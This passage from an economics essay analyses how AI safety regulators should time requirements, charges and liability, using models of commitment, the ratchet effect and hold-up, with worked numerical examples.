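The regulator's beliefs can also decide the outcome on their own. This does not happen with types of 0.6 and 0.2, where a high-cost developer never invests whatever the regulator believes. It does happen when the types are closer together. Take 0.55 and 0.50, again equally likely, with F at 0.005. D'Amato and Dijkstra's analysis then allows three different equilibria:

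| Who invests | Requirement after an investment | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both types | 0.656 | 0.177 |
| The low-cost type always, the high-cost type with probability 0.38 | 0.661 | 0.198 |
| The low-cost type only | 0.667 | 0.211 |

The two requirements, 0.656 and 0.667, are almost identical, but the high-cost developer is so close to indifferent about investing that the small difference decides whether it invests. It pays 0.125 if it doesn't invest. If it invests, it pays 0.123 in all under the lower requirement and 0.127 under the higher one. The regulator therefore turns out to be right whether it believes that both types invest or that only low-cost developers do. In the first case it sets the lower requirement, and both types invest. In the second it sets the higher one, and the high-cost developer doesn't invest.

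In the middle-case equilibrium, a higher fixed cost oddly goes with more investment and a lower social cost. The high-cost developer invests only some of the time because it is indifferent between investing and not investing. If investment became more expensive, the developer would stay indifferent only if the requirement became more lenient, and the regulator would relax the requirement only if it thought high-cost developers were investing more often. I don't expect anyone to observe this in practice, but it shows how much the outcome can depend on expectations rather than costs.

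These three outcomes coexist for any F between about 0.003 and 0.007. The developer would prefer the one in which both types invest, since it brings the most lenient requirement, but D'Amato and Dijkstra point out that it can choose only whether to invest, not what the regulator believes. For AI, this suggests that a regulator should interpret safety spending carefully. If officials treat every new safety team or evaluation method as proof that safety is cheap, developers for whom it is expensive will avoid such spending, which will appear to confirm the officials' belief.

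### What each choice loses

With types of 0.6 and 0.2, the two regimes' losses have different causes. Under commitment, both types invest, so the whole loss comes from a requirement that fits neither. Social cost is 0.006 higher than it should be for the high-cost developer and 0.009 higher for the low-cost developer, an average of 0.007 for any F. Under waiting, every developer faces the best requirement for the methods it uses, so the whole loss comes from missing investment.

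| Fixed cost F | Social cost, first best | Social cost, commitment | Lost to poor fit | Social cost, waiting | Lost to missing investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.155 | 0.163 | 0.007 | 0.177 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.193 | 0.007 | 0.192 | 0.006 |
| 0.06 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.007 | 0.250 | 0.055 |

(Small discrepancies are due to rounding.)

When F is below about 0.048, commitment is better because the high-cost developer's investment would be well worth its cost, and that developer doesn't invest if the regulator waits. Between 0.048 and 0.056, waiting is slightly better. The investment is so expensive that society loses little when a high-cost developer skips it, while the low-cost developer still invests and gets a requirement that suits it. From 0.056 to 0.0625, waiting also stops the low-cost developer from investing, so commitment is clearly better.

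A small increase in the fixed cost F can turn a slight advantage for waiting into a much larger disadvantage. At F = 0.05, waiting saves 0.001 compared with commitment, but at F = 0.06 it costs 0.047 more. A regulator with only a rough idea of F would therefore have good reason to commit.

But that advice depends on how far apart the cost types are. If they are 0.9 and 0.05 instead, the high-cost developer gains so little from the new methods that its investment is worth at most 0.013 to society. A single requirement fits both types badly and loses 0.031. The cost is 0.161 plus F with commitment and 0.137 plus half of F with waiting, so waiting is better at every F for which both types ought to invest.

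D'Amato and Dijkstra conclude that with quotas, commitment generally gives higher welfare. Their result assumes that a high-cost firm would still invest under the strictest requirement if the fixed cost were low enough. With the formulas used here and a low-cost type of 0.2, this assumption holds only if the high-cost type is below 0.36, and commitment is then never worse than waiting. The main example has the same low-cost type but a high-cost type of 0.6, so the assumption fails and waiting can give higher welfare.

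Nobody knows how much the types differ in frontier AI, but Anthropic's work on reducing the overhead of its classifiers suggests that they could differ greatly. A regulator that had to set a requirement in early 2025, without knowing whether that work would succeed, would in effect have been setting one level for two very different possible developers.

Other models of pollution control also favor commitment, under their own assumptions. Moner-Colonques and Rubio (2015), in *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Environmental Policy*, find that committing is better than not committing when the regulator uses a standard. *Adoption subsidy versus technology standards under asymmetric information* (2008) gives a different reason to commit. When the policymaker does not know how much adoption costs, it tends to raise its subsidies over time, and firms that expect this put off investing.

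### The assumptions behind the result

The case for commitment depends on the investment being worthwhile for both types. If it is worthwhile only for the low-cost type, it is socially optimal for a high-cost developer not to invest, and waiting can achieve the first best. For example, with types of 0.9 and 0.05 and F at 0.02, only the low-cost developer invests, each type gets the right requirement, and the average social cost is 0.147. The lowest average a committed regulator can achieve is about 0.181. In frontier AI, some safety methods may likewise be worth the investment for one developer's systems but do little for another's.

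D'Amato and Dijkstra leave out the benefits that one firm's investment can have for others. For example, a developer that publishes a better alignment method helps its rivals make their systems safer too. They note that when other firms benefit, a regulator that fixes the requirement first might make it stricter to encourage investment. A regulator that waits cannot do this, because the developer has already made its investment decision.

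The model also works only if the regulator can observe the safety level. An AI regulator may have to judge a system from its behavior on a limited set of tests, without seeing its training data or inner workings. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) explains how this adds statistical uncertainty on top of the developer's information advantage. Buhl and colleagues add that some of what developers know is tacit and may be hard to pass on even if a law requires them to share it.

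Poor measurement can remove much of the benefit of commitment, even when the regulator keeps its promise. Suppose a system with a true safety level of 0.5 can pass a test meant to require 0.714. A developer that aims only to pass will stop at 0.5, and the remaining harm will be 0.125 instead of 0.041. The investment now saves a high-cost developer 0.05 rather than 0.102, so it will no longer invest if F is above 0.05.

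The example also assumes that everyone knows how much harm remains at each level of safety. If harm turned out to be twice as large as the regulator had thought, the best single requirement would be 0.833. Keeping the requirement at 0.714 would then leave society worse off by 0.017, more than double the loss from not knowing the developer's type. This is a reason to wait if, as in Malik's model, information about harm arrives regardless of what the developer does.

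The regulator may not even know how likely each level of research productivity is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a regulator that has to commit before anyone knows how productive safety research is. The regulator promises both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on how long it will delay development. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much risk safety research removes, so a guarantee has to hold at every level of productivity that the regulator cannot rule out.

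Gan's numerical scenario is based on judgments, not measurements, by the AI Futures Project, a group that has published proposals for pacing AI development. In the scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did any safety research. Bringing the risk down to the ceiling would take at least 17 months even if the developer devoted all its computing power to safety, and the limit on delay allows 30 months for development as a whole. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator cannot keep its promises on both risk and delay, however the developer divides its computing power.

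In the simple example, by contrast, a regulator that had no idea of the odds could play safe by requiring 0.625, the best level for a high-cost developer. Both types would still invest, and the average social cost would rise only from 0.143 to 0.148, before F. A mistake does little harm there because the developer can reach any level of safety short of perfection at moderate cost. In Gan's scenario, the developer cannot reach some levels in the time available, and a regulator that committed to one of them would have to break its promise.

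D'Amato and Dijkstra also rule out some more direct solutions. A regulator that could order the investment would not need to induce it. But Amacher and Malik note that even the US Clean Water Act, which bases its standards on the "best available technologies," lets firms comply by other means. Dijkstra notes that a government can sometimes control an investment through licenses, as with a new factory, but that firms need no license for much of their research and development. Most safety investment by AI developers is unlicensed research and development.

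In the main example, a regulator could also let the developer choose between meeting 0.833 and meeting 0.625 while paying 0.06, with a heavy fine for anything lower. A high-cost developer would save 0.091 in running costs at the lower level, so it would pay the 0.06, while a low-cost developer would save only 0.030 and would choose the stricter level. Both would invest, and the regulator would reach the first best whether it acted early or late. D'Amato and Dijkstra prove that such a contract exists but set it aside as unrealistic, because regulators may be unable to verify a firm's technology or may lack the power to demand such payments.

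Finally, the developer in this model makes only one investment and meets only one requirement. A frontier developer releases a new AI model every few months, and the regulator learns about its costs from how it meets one requirement before setting the next.

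## Holding back today to avoid stricter rules tomorrow

If a developer meets one safety requirement easily, the regulator may conclude that the developer could do more, and set a stricter requirement next time. A developer that expects this has a reason to do worse than it could. Economists call this the **ratchet effect**.

The idea comes from central planning. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied state-owned firms that produced less than they could because a planner who saw a good year would demand more the next year. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, mention a similar case of garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories so as not to look too productive.

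### Why an efficient firm hides

Freixas and colleagues reduce the problem to two periods and a firm whose productivity is either high or low. The firm knows its productivity, but the planner knows only the probability of each level. In each period the planner offers a payment that rises with output, and the firm decides how much to produce. The planner cannot promise in the first period what it will offer in the second.

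In the second period, a planner who knows that the firm is productive will set terms on which the firm only just covers its costs. A planner who is unsure has to offer terms that keep an unproductive firm in business, and a productive firm makes a profit on those terms. This profit is larger when the planner is more convinced that the firm is unproductive.

In the first period, a productive firm can hide its productivity by producing as little as an unproductive firm. It compares the profit it would lose now by hiding with the extra profit it would make later. If the later profit is large enough, the firm always hides, and if the later profit is small enough, the firm never does. In between, the firm hides some of the time. If it always hid in this case, the planner would learn nothing from low output, and the later terms would not be generous enough to make hiding worthwhile. If it never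 hid, the planner would conclude from low output that the firm was unproductive, and hiding would be very profitable.

By the same comparison, the contract that worked for a single requirement in the running example can fail when there are later models. In that example, a low-cost developer chose a safety level of 0.833 over a level of 0.625 with a payment of 0.06, and was 0.030 better off. Suppose the regulator uses that choice to set the requirement for later models, at 0.833 for a developer that has shown itself to be low-cost and 0.625 for one that seems high-cost, with no further payments. Choosing the lenient level now still leaves the low-cost developer 0.030 worse off, but it saves 0.030 on every later model. With three later models and no discounting, it gives up 0.03 to gain 0.09.

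### What the regulator pays to find out

The regulator can discourage hiding by charging more for the lenient level. With three later models, it would have to charge about 0.12, twice the original payment, and a developer that really is high-cost would have to pay this too. In Freixas and colleagues' model, the planner instead raises the first-period bonus, so that a productive firm gives up more by producing little. But they also found that if the future matters a great deal and the two kinds of firm are much alike, getting them to behave differently costs more than the planner gains from telling them apart.

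Rewards can also attract the wrong firm. Suppose the regulator pays developers to choose the strict level instead of charging them for the lenient one. The reward would again have to be about 0.12 to persuade a low-cost developer to reveal itself. But the strict level costs a high-cost developer only 0.091 more than the lenient one, so one with little to lose by leaving the market might take the reward and then leave before the stricter requirements arrived. Laffont and Tirole found that with two types of firm, a regulator generally has to guard against each type imitating the other.

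Their main result concerns a firm whose efficiency can lie anywhere within a range. They prove that no first-period scheme gets every type of firm to reveal its efficiency. A firm that imitates one less efficient by a small amount ε loses only an amount proportional to ε² in the first period, because it was already making its best choice and profit changes very little near its maximum. In the second period, it keeps the whole difference in efficiency as profit, which is a gain proportional to ε. When ε is small enough, the gain exceeds the loss, so the firm is always better off hiding its efficiency.

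Laffont and Tirole also show that a regulator able to commit in advance would offer the same terms in both periods and ignore whatever it learned in the first. The firm would then have no reason to hide information, although ignoring that information looks wasteful. They doubt that many regulators could do this, since one administration cannot bind the next and nobody can write a contract today about technologies they cannot yet describe. Both obstacles seem at least as serious for frontier AI as for the regulated industries they had in mind.

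### An industry that wants to look incapable

AI regulators do not usually pay developers for performance, so a model built around a standard is a closer fit. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, treats a whole industry as one player with private knowledge of how good it is at innovating. As D'Amato and Dijkstra summarize it, the game runs as follows:

1. The regulator sets an emission standard for the first period.
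2. The industry chooses how much to invest in research.
3. The regulator forms a new view of the industry's ability and sets a standard for the second period.
4. The industry chooses its research investment again.

In the second period, the industry has no future standard to influence, so it does what the current one makes worthwhile. In the first period, it underinvests because poor progress lowers the regulator's confidence in the industry's ability to innovate and leads to a more lenient second standard. The regulator anticipates this and sets a stricter first standard than it otherwise would, which partly offsets the underinvestment, presumably because being unprepared for a stricter standard is worse for the industry. But an industry that really is bad at innovating also faces the stricter standard.

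In this model, the regulator always sets the standard before the industry invests, and the industry still holds back. Setting each requirement in advance therefore does not commit the regulator if it can still choose the next one based on what it has seen.

Suppose a regulator announces every January what share of jailbreak attempts a developer's models must block that year, currently 95 percent. In the spring, a developer that ships four models a year finds a cheap way to block 99 percent. If it uses the method in its summer model, it can expect a 99 percent requirement next January. By holding the method back, it can keep meeting the 95 percent requirement and still have a cheap way to comply if the regulator tightens the rule anyway. Meanwhile, three models are released with weaker protection than they could have had.

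Several competing firms may not behave like the single player in Yao's model. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, accepts that firms have a motive to suppress innovation but finds that competition also gives them a motive to innovate, because a stricter standard may also burden their rivals.

### Waiting until the harm is known

In Malik's model of uncertain damage, the regulator has a better reason to wait, because information about the harm arrives whatever the firm does. But the firm still underinvests to influence the quota, because the regulator weighs the harm against the cost of avoiding it, and that cost depends on how much the firm has invested.

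In the running example, suppose the regulator knows that the developer is low-cost, and the harm will turn out to be either 0.1 or 1.9 times the average estimate, with equal odds. A regulator that commits requires 0.833, the best level for average harm, and the developer invests. If the developer has invested, a regulator that waits can require 0.333 when the harm is small and 0.905 when it is large, which lowers the average social cost by 0.021.

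However, a developer that has not invested will face requirements of only 0.091 or 0.655. Its running cost will average 0.109, compared with 0.046 if it invests, so it invests only if the fixed cost is below 0.063. The investment is worth 0.125 to society, about twice that threshold.

| Fixed cost | Social cost, commitment | Social cost, waiting | Does the developer invest if the regulator waits? |
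|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.133 | 0.112 | Yes |
| 0.08 | 0.163 | 0.187 | No |

Waiting is better in the first row and worse in the second by about the same amount. The firm in Malik's model chooses how much to invest, not just whether to, so its investment would shrink gradually instead of stopping at a threshold. Either way, the argument for waiting is stronger when people disagree widely about the harm, and weaker when the safety investment is expensive for the developer but valuable to everyone else.

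### Two kinds of hold-up

Economists call it **hold-up** when one party invests too little because another can change the terms once the money is spent. Hold-up can also harm the regulator. Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, point out that many environmental rules work only if firms first make irreversible investments that reduce the cost of compliance. A firm may force the regulator to drop such a rule by not investing.

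The dollar example in the opening section contains both problems. Suppose the regulator announces the strict level. A low-cost developer that invests and complies will pay $55 million. If it does nothing, a regulator that cares only about the present case will relax the requirement to the moderate level, so the developer will have held up the regulator and will pay $40 million.

Now suppose the regulator announces the moderate level. The developer would pay $25 million if it invested and $40 million if it did not, so it would like to invest. But once it had invested, the regulator would prefer the strict level, as in the opening section, and the developer's cost would rise to $55 million. A developer that foresees this hold-up, this time by the regulator, will not invest.

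Both cases end with no investment and a moderate requirement. The developer gains from the first kind of hold-up, so it would prefer a regulator who can be persuaded to relax the requirement, but in the second kind it misses a $15 million saving that a firm promise not to tighten would have secured. A developer that asks for stable rules might therefore sincerely want protection against tightening and still hope for flexibility when a deadline approaches. A regulator can protect against the second kind by promising not to tighten the rules for some years, but protecting against the first requires a credible refusal to relax them.

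A regulator finds it hardest to refuse to relax a requirement when no firm has prepared for it. If one developer out of five cannot comply, the regulator can keep that developer's model off the market, and customers can use the other four. If all five have declined to invest, enforcing the requirement would leave customers with no models to use. Gersbach and Glazer show that tradeable permits can solve this problem, because they allow an equilibrium in which every firm invests and the government imposes the rule, even if nobody trades a permit. This seems hard to apply to frontier AI, since a permit has to entitle its owner to a measurable amount of something, and catastrophic risk has no agreed unit.

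Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, offers a different explanation of how such rules survive. In his model, firms do not know whether the government will be able to grant relief at the deadline. The agency always wants to enforce the standard because it answers to the legislators who fought for it. The president may want to relax the standard but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the agency. If relief comes, the government excuses whatever shortfall remains after the firm's early investment.

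Suppose a firm thinks relief will come with probability r, and that making a given improvement at the last minute costs n times as much as making it early. With the cost functions Kleit uses, the firm makes this fraction of the early investment that would be best for society:

(1 − r)(1 + n) / (1 + (1 − r)n)

If n is 3, a firm that sees a 50 percent chance of relief still makes 80 percent of the ideal investment. At a 90 percent chance it makes 31 percent, and if it is certain of relief it makes none. So a regulator may not need a perfectly credible threat, as long as developers have real doubt about whether it would back down.

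US fuel economy standards fit this story reasonably well. Congress set them in 1975 for model years from 1978 onward. Carmakers petitioned for relief in 1984 and 1985, and the government granted it, but only at the start of the affected model years, when it was too late to redesign the cars. Carmakers also won delays to the pollution standards of the 1970s, though they eventually installed the control devices. An AI developer would need much less notice than a carmaker to change its product. It could probably add filters or restrict access within weeks, but it could not make up for a year of neglected alignment research.

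### What holding back would look like

A developer that was holding back would not announce it. Three kinds of behavior would be consistent with holding back, but each also has innocent explanations.

| Behavior | How it could help a developer hold back | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a safety method unpublished or unused | The regulator does not learn that more safety is affordable | Attackers could study the method, rivals could copy it, or it may not be reliable yet |
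| Writing loose thresholds into its own safety policy | The developer can meet them without showing how much more it could do | Nobody knows yet which measurements matter, or lawyers want to avoid promises that could end in court |
| Claiming that a requirement is infeasible | The regulator may relax or postpone it | The claim may be true |

Timing is one way to tell these explanations apart. A developer that worries about the ratchet effect has a reason to publish more just after a regulator fixes a requirement than just before, but a developer that worries about attackers does not. If a company claims that a standard is impossible to meet and then meets it within weeks of losing the argument, it probably had a method in reserve, although a real breakthrough under pressure would look the same from outside. The most direct evidence would be a method that a developer's own tests show to be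 cheap and effective but that it has not put into any product, much like the hidden inventories at Levi's. A regulator would need access to internal research records to find this.

Anthropic published the sharp fall in the computing overhead of its classifiers, which is some evidence against the ratchet effect. A developer worried about that effect would keep such news to itself. But a developer has a reason to withhold such a figure only if a regulator is likely to turn it into a requirement. One that thinks this unlikely can publish the figure and benefit from the good publicity. Openness under weak regulation is therefore only limited evidence of how open developers would be under strong regulation.

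### What could weaken the motive

In all of these models, the firm cares only about its own costs and payments, but some customers will pay for a safer product. In the running example, the strict level costs a low-cost developer 0.030 more per model than the lenient one. If customers would pay an extra 0.04 for the strict level, the developer would choose it whatever the regulator did next. Customer demand probably solves only part of the problem, because a bank will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its accounts but has much less reason to pay for one that is harder to misuse in making a biological weapon.

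A firm also has to get its employees to go along with holding back. Researchers who joined to work on safety may object to leaving a good method unused, and they can quit or tell someone. They build their careers on published results, too. This should make a finished method difficult to suppress, but managers can much more easily deny a project computing power before it produces anything, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish that from an ordinary decision about priorities.

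A regulator can also try to build a reputation for refusing relief. When Kleit extends his game to two rounds, a president who could grant relief may refuse it in the first round so that firms remain unsure whether he will grant it in the second. He does this if the firm has come fairly close to the target, because refusing then has little downside. If the firm has fallen far short, he grants relief, and the firm makes no early investment in the next round. A president who faces an election soon may care less about the next round and grant relief more readily. The first few enforcement decisions under a new AI law may therefore disproportionately affect how much developers invest afterwards.

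Acharya and Ortner (2017), in *Progressive Learning*, cite earlier work showing that the threat of future punishment can stop the stronger party from exploiting what it learns. AI developers can discipline a regulator in a similar way, because they tell governments a good deal voluntarily and could stop if the regulator used one disclosure to tighten the rules. Acharya and Ortner also cite work in which an independent third party takes over the contracting, which likewise encourages firms to reveal what they know.

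One effect of frequent model releases is to give a developer more to gain from hiding information now. A developer that ships several models a year has many future requirements it wants to keep lenient, and they will be set soon. In *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, Gerardi and Maestri study a firm that employs a worker of unknown productivity. They find that if both are extremely patient and the worker is unlikely to be productive, the firm never learns anything about the worker's productivity. Very short gaps between models have much the same effect as great patience, because the developer soon benefits from what it hides.

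Laffont and Tirole's results, however, assume that a firm's efficiency stays roughly constant over time. If a new generation of models needs quite different safeguards, a regulator can infer little about the cost of protecting it from the cost of protecting the last one, so a developer gains less by hiding that earlier cost. Acharya and Ortner show that changing conditions can help reveal private costs even when those costs stay the same. In their model, one party pays another to do a job whose value rises and falls. When the job is worth little and is likely to remain so, a low-cost worker expects to gain little from posing as a high-cost one, and a small bonus is enough to get the worker to reveal its cost. An AI regulator might similarly learn more from a developer about a product line the developer is about to retire than about its flagship, though the information would be less useful.

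The regulator can also decide how often to revise its requirements, regardless of how often developers release models. Heyes (1995), in *Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries*, considers an agency that must update its standards to reflect better technology but can choose when. Longer lags tend to encourage research by the regulated industry and discourage research by outside suppliers. An AI regulator that revised its requirements every three years instead of every year might therefore get more safety research from large developers and less from independent firms that hope to sell them safety tools.

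## Charging for risk instead of requiring a level of safety

When a developer finds a cheaper way to make its systems safe, a regulator that sets safety requirements has a reason to require more safety. If the regulator instead uses a **charge**, which is a payment the developer makes for each unit of remaining risk or harm, the same discovery gives the regulator a reason to lower the rate. Waiting to set the rate can therefore be better than committing to it in advance, even where committing is better with a requirement.

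The rate falls because the best charge equals the harm done by the last unit of risk the developer leaves in place. In the running example, each additional unit of risk does more harm than the one before. A developer with cheap methods removes most of its risk, so the last unit it leaves does little harm, and a low rate is enough. A regulator who knew everything would set these levels:

| Developer | Best requirement | Best charge |
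|---|---|---|
| Has not invested | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Has invested, high-cost type | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Has invested, low-cost type | 0.833 | 0.167 |

In each row, the requirement and the charge lead to the same level of safety. Under a charge, the developer chooses that level itself, because it raises safety until a further increase would cost more than it saves in charges. With a charge t and a cost type θ, it stops at t/θ. The ratchet effect should also reverse, since a developer would now want to look low-cost.

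### The same developer facing a charge

D'Amato and Dijkstra also analyzed their 2017 model with an emission tax in place of the quota. Suppose the safety investment has a fixed cost of 0.06, and the regulator waits to set the charge until the developer has decided whether to invest. The regulator then sets the charge at 0.5 if the developer has not invested and 0.375 if it has. The 0.375 rate is the best one for a high-cost developer, and the regulator does not need to adjust it for a low-cost developer, which will remove all its risk at any rate above 0.2.

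Investing saves a high-cost developer 0.117 in running costs and charges, about twice the fixed cost, and saves a low-cost developer even more, so both types invest. The average social cost is 0.204, excluding the charge because it is a transfer from the developer to the government. With a requirement set after the same investment decision, neither type invested and social cost was 0.250.

The regulator's beliefs are also less harmful under a charge. When officials took investment as a sign of low costs, they set a stricter requirement, which deterred high-cost developers from investing. Under a charge, the same belief would lead them to lower the rate to 0.167, making investment more attractive. D'Amato and Dijkstra prove that when the regulator sets the tax after investment, their model has only one equilibrium, in which both types invest.

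If the regulator commits to a charge of 0.375, a developer that does nothing also pays this rate instead of 0.5, so doing nothing becomes cheaper. Investing then saves a high-cost developer only 0.047, which is less than the fixed cost. To persuade it to invest, the regulator has to raise the charge to about 0.424. The developer then chooses a safety level of 0.707, higher than the 0.625 that would be best for it, and social cost rises to 0.206. If the regulator instead accepted that the high-cost developer won't invest, social cost would be slightly higher, at 0.208.

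If the fixed cost were below 0.047, a charge of 0.375 would be enough to make both types invest, and timing would make no difference. As the fixed cost rises in D'Amato and Dijkstra's model, a committed regulator first raises the tax to keep the high-cost firm investing, then stops trying to make that firm invest, and at still higher fixed costs stops trying with the low-cost firm too. They find that waiting is at least as good as committing, except possibly in one range of fixed costs.

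The running example is unusual in one way. The low-cost developer removes all of its risk, and D'Amato and Dijkstra's assumptions exclude this. They cite work by Goodkind and Coggins showing that such cases favor taxes, because a firm that has eliminated its pollution cannot overshoot any further. The comparison is therefore worth repeating with types of 0.55 and 0.50, where some risk always remains:

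| Policy, with a fixed cost of 0.06 | Social cost, types 0.6 and 0.2 | Social cost, types 0.55 and 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement fixed first | 0.203 | 0.232 |
| Requirement set afterwards | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Charge fixed first | 0.206 | 0.237 |
| Charge set afterwards | 0.204 | 0.232 |

In both columns, the regulator does better to commit to a requirement early but to wait before setting a charge. The early requirement is the best of the four policies, though in the second column its lead over the late charge is too small to show after rounding. A regulator who cannot make a credible promise should therefore seriously consider a charge.

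However, charges are not always better for such a regulator. With the original types and a fixed cost of 0.05, a late requirement has a social cost of 0.192 and a late charge has one of 0.194. The late charge gets both types to invest, but it is less well suited to them. D'Amato and Dijkstra could not rank the two instruments in general when the regulator waits.

### Why the textbook comparison can mislead

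The usual view in economics textbooks is that taxes encourage investment more than quotas do. Under a quota, investing only lowers a firm's cost of meeting the same limit, whereas under a tax the firm can also cut its pollution further and pay less tax. In the running example, investing saves a high-cost developer 0.05 under a fixed requirement of 0.5 and 0.083 under a fixed charge of 0.5.

D'Amato and Dijkstra point out that this comparison uses policies suited to a firm that has not invested. A regulator who expects investment and knows the developer is high-cost would set a requirement of 0.625 or a charge of 0.375. Investing then saves the developer 0.078 under the requirement and 0.047 under the charge, so the ranking reverses. A developer still using old methods would find the stricter requirement very expensive to meet, but under the lower charge it could stay less safe and pay.

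A government may also cut a charge for reasons unrelated to the harm. *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Hepburn, Helm and Mash, 2004) considers a government that sets a high carbon tax to encourage investment and then lowers it to reduce energy prices, redistribute income or win an election. Firms that foresee the cut do not invest.

An expected cut encourages investment in D'Amato and Dijkstra's model because the developer gets the lower rate only if it invests. If a high-cost developer expected the charge to fall to 0.3 whatever it did, investing would save it just 0.03, so it wouldn't invest. An AI regulator under pressure to help the whole industry might well cut the charge even for developers that hadn't invested.

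The type of investment matters too. In Dijkstra's model of a firm that invests in extra capacity, the best tax rate rises with that investment. A developer that expected a late charge might therefore spend more on safety methods but hesitate to expand its product.

### When the harm becomes known later

The developer can also invest too much. Tarui and Polasky (2005), in *Environmental regulation with technology adoption, learning and strategic behavior*, studied a simplified version of Malik's model of uncertain damage. According to D'Amato and Dijkstra's summary, a firm facing a regulator who waits underinvests under a quota and overinvests under a tax. With cost and harm formulas like those in the running example, welfare is higher under the tax.

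The earlier example of uncertain harm shows both errors. If the regulator waits to learn the harm, the safety investment is worth 0.125 to society. The developer invests only if the fixed cost is below 0.063 under a late requirement, but invests whenever it is below 0.186 under a late charge.

At a fixed cost of 0.08, the developer invests under the late charge, and social cost is 0.142, compared with 0.163 for an early requirement and 0.187 for a late one. At a fixed cost of 0.15, the developer still invests under the late charge, mostly to get a lower rate, and the investment raises social cost from 0.187 to 0.212. D'Amato and Dijkstra's model cannot produce this overinvestment because they assume that investment is always worth its cost.

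Overinvestment in safety could be a problem for frontier AI because a developer could waste money on methods that lower its charge but do little for safety, particularly if officials base the charge on its spending.

### Prices and quantities

The standard comparison of the two instruments is Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), in which he asked whether a planner should set a price or order an amount. If the planner knows all the costs and benefits, both methods give the same result. Otherwise, ordering a fixed amount leaves the cost uncertain, while the amount itself is uncertain if the planner fixes a price.

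Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price is

σ²(C″ + B″) / 2(C″)²

Here σ² measures how wrong the planner's estimate of marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) is likely to be. C″ is how quickly marginal cost rises, and B″, which is negative, is how quickly marginal benefit (the benefit of one more unit) falls. A price is better if marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls, and an order is better if it rises more slowly.

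If marginal cost is nearly flat, a small mistake in the price causes a large mistake in the amount. D'Amato and Dijkstra's 2015 paper on an industry of small firms gives the example of the UK government's fixed price for solar electricity. People installed far more panels than forecast, partly because panel costs fell unexpectedly, and the government had to review its prices ahead of schedule, in November 2011. A fixed AI charge could likewise lead developers to use a safeguard far more than forecast if its cost fell as quickly as that of Anthropic's classifiers did.

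If benefits change sharply at some point, the planner must not miss it. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to provide them may be inefficient, but offering a price and hoping the right number turns up would be worse. Catastrophic risks from AI may be like this if the danger rises steeply below some level of safety. Everyday errors seem better suited to a charge, because the thousandth wrong answer probably does about as much harm as the first.

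In D'Amato and Dijkstra's pollution model, a tax equal to the marginal harm (the harm per extra unit of pollution) achieves the first-best outcome whenever that harm is constant, whether the regulator acts early or late. This may not hold if the firm is also a monopolist. In *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Environmental Policy*, Moner-Colonques and Rubio find that, with a monopolist, committing to a tax in advance is better when marginal harm is constant, and setting the tax afterwards is best when marginal harm rises with pollution.

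Uncertainty about benefits does not appear in Weitzman's formula because it affects a charge and a requirement equally, unless costs and benefits move together. If a more capable model is both harder to make safe and more dangerous, a charge would lead the developer to leave the most risk in the models where risk does the most harm, which would favor a requirement.

D'Amato and Dijkstra adapt Weitzman's rule to a firm whose cost type is unknown. When marginal costs and marginal harm follow straight lines and both types invest, a committed requirement beats a charge if

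pl + (1 − p)h < d

where d is how quickly marginal harm rises. Oddly, the probability of a *high-cost* developer, p, multiplies the *low-cost* slope, l, and the reverse is true for the other term. In the running example, the left side is 0.4 and d is 1, so the requirement is better.

A regulator that is almost certain the developer is high-cost will set either instrument at nearly the right level for that type. Almost all the remaining loss comes from the unlikely case of a low-cost developer, and its size depends on the low-cost slope, which explains the odd weighting. At a 90 percent chance of a high-cost developer, the left side is 0.24, although the average slope is 0.56.

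### Liability and fines as charges on AI

Liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its systems cause, is probably the nearest thing to a charge in AI policy. A fine also works as a charge if it grows with the harm, but a flat fine for missing a required level of safety only enforces the requirement.

In theory, liability could do better than any policy in the table above. If the developer had to pay for all remaining harm, its own costs would equal the social cost. It would then invest when it should and choose the right level of safety for its type, and the regulator would not have to know its costs. With types of 0.6 and 0.2 and a fixed cost of 0.06, the result is the first best, 0.195.

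A developer's incentive to invest in safety depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm however careful it was, so better safety methods reduce its bill. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, and a court might expect more care from a developer that had better methods available. Negligence could therefore discourage investment in the same way as a requirement set afterwards.

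Even strict liability fails if the developer is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $200 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk.

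It may also be hard to show which developer caused the harm. If criminals used several companies' models to plan an attack, or a model gave advice that was also available elsewhere, a court might not be able to assign responsibility. Raising the damages in cases that victims can prove would restore the incentive on average. If victims could trace only a quarter of the harm, for example, damages would have to be four times as large. But larger damages make it even more likely that the developer cannot pay.

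A regulator could avoid relying on courts by charging for risk before any harm occurs, but it would have to measure that risk. Weitzman notes in a footnote that prices are at a serious disadvantage when output is hard to measure on a continuous scale and a pass-or-fail test is cheap. His example is a mine that pollutes nearby water. Nobody can easily measure how much pollution seeps into the ground, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed anti-pollution equipment. Similarly, AI regulators can check whether a developer runs a particular classifier more easily than they can measure how much catastrophic risk remains. Charges raise further problems when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk.

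### Insurance and staged access

Insurance could turn a huge but unlikely liability into a regular payment. The premium would act as a charge on risk, and an insurer could lower it at the next renewal if the developer had invested in safety. However, insurance also creates moral hazard, because a developer has less reason to be careful when the insurer will pay for an accident.

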